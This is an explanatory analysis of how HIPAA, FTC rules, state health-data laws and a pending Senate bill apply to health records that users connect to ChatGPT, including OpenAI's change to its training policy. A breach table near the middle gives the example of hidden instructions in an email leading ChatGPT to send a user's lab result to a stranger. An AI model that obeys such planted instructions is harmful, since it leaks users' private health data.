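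Data from other sources may be outside HIPAA from the start. A company that sells blood tests directly to customers, takes only card payments and sends no electronic claims may not be a covered entity, although the laboratory that analyses the blood may be. A heart-rate reading from Dana's own watch usually has no HIPAA protection, because no provider or insurer has created or received it. If she connects all three sources to ChatGPT, OpenAI's copies all have the same status under HIPAA, even though the originals do not.

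### An intermediary that also works for insurers

An intermediary such as b.well may have HIPAA duties in another part of its business. For example, if it also ran a health-record app for Dana's insurer, it would be the insurer's business associate for that app, and HIPAA would apply to the information in it.

Even if b.well ran a product for an insurer, the records it fetches for ChatGPT would not automatically fall under HIPAA. HHS gives the example of a developer that supplies one version of an app to an insurer and sells another directly to consumers. The developer must follow HIPAA for the insurer's version but not for the consumer version, as long as it keeps the two versions' data separate. b.well would not meet that condition if it added ChatGPT users' data to the insurer's product.

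The separation also matters to Dana in practice because her insurer, which already has her claims, may not have the doctor's notes or home readings that she shares with an app. HIPAA does not determine what b.well may do with the consumer copy, so she depends on b.well's contract with OpenAI, b.well's own promises and other laws.

b.well's work could also resemble that of a clearinghouse, because it converts records from many hospitals into a common form. But a HIPAA clearinghouse converts data to or from the standard formats for transactions such as claims. Tidying lab results for a language model probably doesn't count. Jill DeGraff of b.well likewise describes HIPAA as governing information inside the health care system, not data that people share directly with consumer products.

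### What a hospital can share without consent

Even under HIPAA, a hospital can use and share Dana's result without her consent for treatment, payment and "health care operations", a broad category that includes quality reviews, staff training and audits. Her result could reach a specialist, her insurer and an outside auditor. If another health system buys the hospital, her record can go to the new owner.

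HIPAA also permits disclosures for public purposes. Hospitals can report infectious diseases to health departments, report suspected child abuse to the authorities, and warn someone about a serious threat. Researchers can sometimes use identifiable records without consent if an ethics or privacy board approves a waiver.

Courts and police can also obtain medical records from hospitals. A hospital may answer a lawyer's subpoena without a judge's order if the lawyer shows that they made a reasonable effort to notify the patient or get a protective order. It may give records to police who have a warrant, and it may give police a few details, such as a name and type of injury, to help them find a suspect. These procedures are stricter than a company's promise to follow valid legal requests.

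Dana can ask the hospital for a list of people and organisations that received her information in the past six years. The hospital can leave out disclosures for treatment, payment and operations, which usually make up most disclosures.

HIPAA stops applying to information that a hospital has properly de-identified, either by removing 18 types of identifier or by having an expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. The hospital can then sell the data without asking patients, including to companies that want to train AI models on it.

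## The US laws that apply to health data outside HIPAA

HIPAA does not protect OpenAI's copy of Dana's HbA1c result, but several other laws may. Two are federal laws enforced by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency. The rest are state laws, so Dana's rights depend partly on where she lives.

| Law | When it applies | Main duty | Who enforces it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
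| FTC Act, Section 5 | A business deceives consumers or treats them unfairly | Keep privacy promises and avoid unjustified harm | FTC | Usually an order for a first violation, then a little over $50,000 for each breach of the order |
| Health Breach Notification Rule | Someone obtains data from a personal health record without the person's permission | Tell the person, the FTC and sometimes the media | FTC | A little over $50,000 per violation |
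| Washington's My Health My Data Act | A business handles the health data of people in Washington | Get consent for anything the service doesn't need, and delete data on request | State attorney general and individuals | Up to $7,500 per violation in state cases; damages and legal fees in private ones |
| Nevada's consumer health data law | A business handles the health data of people in Nevada | Much the same as in Washington | State attorney general | Fines for deceptive trade practices |
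| California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act | A health provider, or a business that the act treats as one, holds medical information | Get permission to disclose it or use it for unrelated purposes | Public prosecutors and individuals | $1,000 per patient for a negligent release, and larger fines for deliberate misuse |
| General state privacy laws | A business above a certain size handles residents' personal data | In most of these states, get consent before using sensitive data | Mostly attorneys general | Often up to $7,500 per violation |

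### What the FTC can do about a broken promise

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. Consumers cannot sue under Section 5, so they depend on the FTC to bring a case.

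The best-known health case involved GoodRx, a prescription discount company. EPIC's *FTC Fines GoodRx $1.5 Million for Unauthorized Disclosure of Health Information* (2023) quotes GoodRx's promise to "never share personal or health information with advertisers or other third parties". According to the FTC, GoodRx sent Facebook and Google details of users' prescriptions and health conditions. In February 2023, GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million and stop sharing health data for advertising. The FTC sought the penalty under the Health Breach Notification Rule because it generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 of the FTC Act.

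Other cases were similar. The online therapy company BetterHelp paid $7.8 million for refunds in 2023. Inside Privacy reported that in May of that year, the maker of the fertility app Premom agreed to a $100,000 penalty for sharing users' health information and failing to tell them.

On 29 July 2026 the FTC, together with Utah and California, sued the telehealth company Hims & Hers. They allege that the company promised privacy but gave Meta, Snap and others customer lists and records of what people did on its website. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

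Zweifel-Keegan points out in *A view from DC* that Hims's 2023 privacy policy openly disclosed that it might share health data with advertisers. The FTC still alleges deception because the company's marketing gave customers a different impression. By the same reasoning, an accurate privacy notice might not excuse OpenAI if something else it published misled people. Its July announcement, which is still online, contains the old promise about training. OpenAI could reply that the announcement is dated and describes the product as it was then, and that its current help page gives the current rule.

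By Zweifel-Keegan's count, the FTC brought only one other new privacy case under Section 5 between January 2025 and the Hims lawsuit. That case was a settlement with the owner of the dating app OkCupid. Three of the FTC's five seats were vacant, and the two remaining commissioners had said they would concentrate on more specific laws, such as the one on children's privacy.

### Does the November change break the FTC's rule on old data?

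The FTC has long held that a company cannot rewrite its privacy policy to loosen the protections it promised for data it has already collected. Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024) mentions a case against Gateway Learning from two decades earlier. In a February 2024 post, the FTC applied the principle to AI, warning that a company may break the law if it starts training on consumers' data and tells them only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. The post isn't binding, but it describes something close to what OpenAI did in November.

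The closest health case is the FTC's 2023 action against the DNA-testing company 1Health. In 2020 the company changed its privacy policy to let it share customers' data with more businesses, including supermarket chains and supplement makers, and applied the change to people who had already sent in their DNA. It agreed to pay $75,000 and to get express consent before sharing health data. Samuel Levine, then the FTC's head of consumer protection, said the law bars companies from "unilaterally applying material privacy policy changes to previously collected data". Because 1Health settled, no court ruled on that view.

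Whether the principle applies to OpenAI depends on which conversations it uses. If a man connected his hospital in August and discussed a biopsy with ChatGPT, he did so while OpenAI was promising not to train on such chats. Training on that conversation now would look a lot like 1Health. Dana's case is different because she connected her hospital on 20 November, the day after the change, so OpenAI collected nothing from it under the July promise.

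The hardest case is a new conversation about old data. If the man starts a new chat about the same biopsy in December, and ChatGPT's reply quotes a report he shared under the July promise, the FTC could argue that OpenAI is applying a looser rule to data it already held. OpenAI could answer that he chose to start the conversation after it published the new rule.

There is a good case against OpenAI. Under its July promise, the setting made no difference to these conversations, but in November OpenAI began to treat it as permission. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2024) interprets the FTC's position strictly, as requiring affirmative consent for retroactive material changes. A switch that is on by default is poor evidence of consent. According to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, the FTC's May 2026 settlement with the location-data company Kochava also refused to count agreement obtained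 through an interface that impairs people's choice. That order binds only Kochava and its subsidiary, but it gives some idea of what the FTC regards as consent.

OpenAI has a reasonable defence too. It has not said that it trains on older conversations. It published a dated notice and rewrote its help page, so the change is harder to call surreptitious, and anyone can switch training off. 1Health neither notified its earlier customers nor asked for their consent, so its settlement doesn't establish whether a notice with an opt-out would have been enough. 1Health's new policy also let it send data to other companies, whereas OpenAI is using conversations to improve its own models. To prove unfairness, though not deception, the FTC would have to show substantial harm, and the risk from training on any one conversation is small.

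On balance, the FTC would have a strong case if OpenAI trained on conversations from before 19 November without asking, and a much weaker one if it trained only on later ones. OpenAI could remove most of the doubt by publishing a cut-off date.

Loeb & Loeb also say that the FTC favours deletion as a remedy. In 2021, the FTC required the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had built with users' photos. Deleting a leading model would cost a company like OpenAI far more than any likely fine.

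### Is ChatGPT Health a personal health record?

HIPAA requires hospitals to tell patients about data breaches, and the FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule places a similar requirement on health apps. The FTC issued the rule in 2009 and first enforced it in 2023, against GoodRx. People originally understood the rule to cover hacking and similar security failures. In 2021, the FTC took the position that an app also causes a breach when it discloses health information without users' permission, according to an Inside Privacy article on the GoodRx case. Amendments that took effect in July 2024 added this position to the rule and made it clearer that the rule covers health apps.

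The rule applies to a "personal health record". This is an electronic record of identifiable health information that has the technical capacity to draw information from multiple sources and is managed, shared and controlled by the individual or mainly for the individual's benefit.

The Health tab almost certainly meets this definition. It can combine records from hospitals, a lab-testing company and a phone. Dana has connected only one hospital, but the definition requires only the capacity to use several sources. She decides what to connect and can remove it, and the record exists for her use, not her hospital's. The rule exempts companies when they work as HIPAA business associates, but OpenAI's work for hospitals doesn't exempt the separate product it offers to Dana.

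It is less clear whether the rule covers someone who connects nothing and only tells ChatGPT about their depression. ChatGPT can draw on many sources, so the FTC might say that the whole service qualifies as a health record. OpenAI could argue that an ordinary chat history is no more a health record than an email account containing a message to a friend about being ill.

The rule also has to fit the event. Here is how it would probably apply to several things that could happen to Dana's lab result:

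| Event | Is it a breach under the rule? |
|---|---|
| An attacker steals a readable copy. | Yes |
| A thief takes an encrypted disk without the key. | Probably not, because the rule covers only unsecured data. |
| Hidden instructions in an email make ChatGPT send the result to a stranger. | Probably yes, even though only one person is affected. |
| OpenAI gives the result to an advertiser without Dana's permission. | Yes, as the FTC alleged in the GoodRx case. |
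| OpenAI trains on a chat that quotes the result. | Probably not, because nobody outside OpenAI obtains it. |
| A trained model later repeats the result to another user. | Possibly, but Dana would have trouble finding out. |

After a breach, OpenAI would have to notify the people affected without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering it. If the breach affected at least 500 people, OpenAI would have to tell the FTC at the same time. It would also have to tell the media in any state where at least 500 residents were affected. A supplier that holds the data for OpenAI, such as b.well, would have to report a breach to OpenAI. Dana would therefore get about the same warning as from her hospital.

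### Consent and deletion in Washington and Nevada

OpenAI acknowledges in its November notice that some information in Health may be "Consumer Health Data" under laws in Washington and Nevada. Both states passed these laws in 2023, and the main requirements took effect in March 2024.

Washington's My Health My Data Act defines health data broadly, to include conditions, medications, vital signs and anything a company infers about a person's health from other information. In the earlier example of the unmentioned pregnancy, ChatGPT's conclusion would be health data. Dana's remark that she is often thirsty would probably count too. The law therefore covers much of what people type into ordinary chats outside Health.

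A company may collect this data only with consent for a specific purpose, or to the extent needed to provide something the person requested. Consent requires a clear, affirmative act, and accepting general terms of use does not count. Sharing the data requires separate consent unless the company must share it to provide the requested service. To sell the data, the company needs a signed authorisation, which expires after a year.

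When Dana asks about her HbA1c, ChatGPT needs the result to answer, so using it requires no extra consent. It is hard to argue that training a future model on her conversation is also necessary, because OpenAI ran Health for nearly four months without training on Health conversations. The law also requires a company to disclose any purpose missing from its health privacy policy, and to get affirmative consent, before using health data for that purpose.

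This is probably the strongest legal argument against the November change. Unlike the FTC's rule on retroactive changes, it could apply to new conversations as well as old ones. OpenAI can respond that its current notice discloses the purpose, at least for data it collects from now on, but disclosure alone is not consent. It could also remove identifying details before training, since the law does not cover properly de-identified data, but a long conversation about an unusual illness is hard to de-identify.

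Washington residents also have a stronger right to deletion than OpenAI promises. The company must delete the data from backups too, which can take up to six months, and must pass the request on to everyone who received the data. OpenAI promises only to delete synced records from its own systems. If Dana lived in Washington, she could require OpenAI to forward her request to b.well. It is an open question whether she could also require OpenAI to remove her data from a model it has already trained.

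Washington's My Health My Data Act lets people sue, because breaking it automatically violates the state's consumer-protection law. Under that law, people can recover their losses and legal fees, and a judge can triple the damages, up to $25,000. Plaintiffs have to show an injury to their business or property, so if OpenAI trained on a chat about someone's miscarriage, distress alone might not be enough for a claim. The first private lawsuit under the act, filed against Amazon in February 2025, was about location data.

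Nevada has similar rules on consent and deletion, but only the attorney general can enforce them. Its definition of health data is also narrower, covering only information that a company uses to identify someone's health status. A chat that contains clues to a pregnancy might not qualify until the company uses them to work out that the person is pregnant.

### Would California treat OpenAI as a health care provider?

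California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act originally covered doctors, health plans and their contractors, but the state later extended it to some consumer software. The act now treats a business as a health care provider if it offers software "designed to maintain medical information" and makes that information available for people to manage, or for diagnosing, treating or managing a condition.

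ChatGPT as a whole, like a word processor, is not designed to maintain medical information. The Health tab fits that description better, since it stores records from hospitals, arranges them into a profile and lets the user review them. OpenAI's statement that Health is not for diagnosis or treatment would not help the company much, because letting people manage their own information is enough for the act to apply.

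If the act applies, OpenAI would need Dana's express permission to use her medical information for anything not necessary to provide health care, with some exceptions. The act covers information from a health care provider, which would include a hospital result quoted in a chat, so training on that chat without her permission could be unlawful. If OpenAI negligently released medical information, each patient could claim $1,000 without proving any loss, although California courts have required evidence that someone actually viewed the data.

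OpenAI would probably argue that Health is a feature of a general assistant and mainly explains records. That argument is weaker for the Health tab than for an ordinary chat, because the tab keeps the records whether or not anyone asks about them. The act's wording seems to favour covering connected data, but no court is known to have ruled on ChatGPT.

### Sensitive-data laws in other states

Many states have passed general privacy laws that cover most kinds of personal data. b.well's *The Higher Floor* puts the number at 23 in 2026. Other counts can differ slightly. Some lawyers, for instance, leave out Florida, whose law applies mainly to a few very large companies.

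Most of these laws treat health information as sensitive and require consent before a company uses it, but Utah and Iowa require only notice and a chance to opt out. People can usually see, correct and delete their data. Attorneys general handle most enforcement, though California also lets people sue over certain data breaches.

The state laws also define health data differently. Virginia's definition of sensitive data covers data that reveals a "diagnosis". Dana's single result of 6.8 percent is not yet a diagnosis, so Virginia's definition might not cover it, while Washington's clearly would.

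By b.well's count, 27 states have no general privacy law. The FTC still protects people there, and state laws against deceptive business practices can also help, but these protections are more limited when a company makes few promises about privacy.

### EPIC and b.well on whether patients lose protection

Sara Geoghegan of EPIC argued in January that it is dangerous for records to lose HIPAA's protection. Since the United States has no comprehensive privacy law, she said, OpenAI can do what it wants with the health data it collects. b.well replied that most patients gain protection when their data goes to an app. b.well has a financial interest in this conclusion because it earns money by connecting records to such apps, but some of its arguments are good.

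b.well relies partly on a code of conduct from the CARIN Alliance, an industry group that works on patients' access to their records. Developers can choose to adopt the code. Those who want a place in the Medicare App Library, a government list of health apps, must adopt it and pass an independent assessment. As b.well describes it, users must accept any material change to an app's privacy notice. Anyone who refuses can take their data and have the app forget them.

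| Right or protection | Hospital's copy under HIPAA | OpenAI's copy under FTC and state law | If the app adopts the CARIN code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent before use | Not needed for treatment, payment or operations | Often needed for uses beyond the service in Washington, Nevada and most states with general laws | No additional rule in b.well's account |
| Protection from looser terms | The hospital cannot go below HIPAA's minimum | The FTC objects to retroactive changes, and Washington requires consent for new purposes | Users must accept a material change or leave |
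| Getting a copy | Yes, nationwide | Yes, in most states with general laws | Users who leave can take their data |
| Deletion | No | Yes, in Washington, Nevada and most states with general laws | Yes, for users who reject new terms |
| Notice of a breach | Within 60 days | Within 60 days for a personal health record | No additional rule in b.well's account |
| Suing over a violation | No | Yes in Washington, and possibly in California | Not under the code itself |
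| De-identified data | The hospital can sell it without asking | Mostly unregulated, but hiding a sale could be deceptive | The app must disclose how it uses and shares the data |
| A new owner | HIPAA continues to apply if the owner is a covered entity | OpenAI's notice allows a transfer | The new owner must keep the protections, or the app must delete the data |

b.well is right that Dana's rights over OpenAI's copy can be stronger than her rights at the hospital. This is clearest for deletion, and for private lawsuits in Washington. It also makes a fair point about the sale of de-identified records. HIPAA still has an advantage in everyday access to records, and its rules apply in every state. Hughes (2026), in *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*, reports that patients will be able to get their records faster under a new HIPAA rule announced in November.

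The Washington law, for instance, applies regardless of what OpenAI promises, so Geoghegan overstated the problem when she said that OpenAI is bound only by its own promises. But she also warned that OpenAI could change its terms, and it did so within the year.

The CARIN code would address her concern if OpenAI followed it. OpenAI's notice does not mention the code, and b.well does not say that OpenAI has adopted it. Under the code, OpenAI would have needed users to accept the November change. If OpenAI had publicly committed to the code and then broken it, the FTC could treat that as deception, but without such a commitment the code does not protect ChatGPT users.

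b.well's argument also has a more basic problem. It compares the two sets of rules as if a record left one and entered the other, but the hospital keeps its original, so Dana doesn't escape any of HIPAA's weaknesses by connecting to ChatGPT. She gains some rights over the second copy, but there is also another company that can lose it, misuse it or receive a subpoena for it.

The law protects that second copy fairly well for someone in Washington, if the state or a private plaintiff enforces it. In a state without a privacy law, protection depends heavily on the FTC. b.well itself describes the FTC's system as built around "the promises a company actually makes". That leaves people exposed when a company promises less, which was EPIC's original concern.

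### The Health Information Privacy Reform Act

A Senate bill, the *Health Information Privacy Reform Act* (S. 3097), would create national rules for health data outside HIPAA. Senator Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican and physician who chairs the Senate health committee, introduced it on 4 November 2025. The committee approved a heavily rewritten version by 22 votes to 0 on 30 July 2026.

The bill would cover information about a person's health or care even if no doctor or insurer had handled it. This would include Dana's synced result, her conversations about it and readings from her watch. The bill would apply to companies that decide why and how to process such information, and to their suppliers, so both OpenAI and b.well would have new duties.

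Most of those duties don't exist yet. Congress would tell the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to write them, in consultation with the FTC, and to make them at least as protective as HIPAA's. Alston & Bird's *HIPRA Advances Out of Senate HELP Committee* (2026) reports that HHS would have 18 months. Its rules would have to specify:

- which uses match people's "reasonable expectations" and therefore need no written permission
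- which uses need written permission, and which are forbidden
- how people can see, correct, move and delete their information
- what security companies must have, and whom they must tell about a breach.

The committee's version would also require written permission for any sale, transfer or marketing use of health information, and would limit companies to the data they reasonably need. The Petrie-Flom Center's *A New Bill Would Extend Health Privacy Law to Your Phone* adds that companies would have to delete data within 30 days of a request. HHS and the FTC would enforce the bill, and people could not sue under it. Stricter state laws, such as Washington's, would still apply.

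The committee strengthened the part on AI. The original bill only required HHS to publish guidance on how HIPAA's "minimum necessary" principle applies to data used for AI. *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA* (Budhraja, 2026) quotes the new text, which requires binding regulations within a year for information used to "train, develop, validate, modify, or operate" an AI model. The rules on training could limit OpenAI's use of health conversations to improve its models, and the rules on operation could limit how much of Dana's medical history ChatGPT gives the model when she asks about breakfast. These limits would depend on how strictly HHS defined "necessary".

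The committee also added a ban on giving health information to government bodies without a warrant, subpoena or other compulsory process. The ban could restrict what OpenAI gives the police, because under its current notice OpenAI can disclose data voluntarily in some circumstances, for example to prevent illegal activity.

The committee removed some protections from the bill. The original version required companies that obtain records through a patient's HIPAA right of access to first warn the patient, in plain language, that HIPAA would no longer protect the information. They also had to explain who else might receive it and get consent before selling it. ChatGPT gets Dana's records through that right of access when she connects her hospital, and many people would probably have learned about the change in protection from the warning. The committee also removed a similar warning for devices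 and apps that generate data such as step counts, and a planned study on paying patients for research data.

The step-count warning and the warning about medical records would both have applied to health apps without further regulations, starting a year after the bill became law. The new ban on giving data to governments also appears to apply directly. Budhraja, who writes for a company that sells health-data software, counts only the step-count warning, but is right that most of the rest of the bill would have done nothing for consumers until HHS wrote its rules.

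Even then, a court might strike down the rules. In his Petrie-Flom Center article, Gary Hsuanyu Liu cites a 2024 HHS rule on the privacy of reproductive health records, which a Texas judge struck down about a year later. S. 3097 would give HHS clearer authority than it had for that rule. But Liu still expects the agencies to write narrow rules that can survive a lawsuit, perhaps treating a fertility log the same way as a step count.

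S. 3097 is not law. IFEBP's legislative tracking page, *Health Information Privacy Reform Act*, lists no action after 4 August, when the bill was placed on the Senate's calendar. It still needs to pass the full Senate and the House and be signed by the president. Enactment is possible but unlikely before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when unfinished bills expire. Another of Cassidy's health bills, on cybersecurity, passed the Senate without opposition in the autumn (Greig, 2026, *Senate passes healthcare cybersecurity bill*). If S. 3097 became law in December 2026, HHS would have until the middle of 2028 to finish the main privacy rules.
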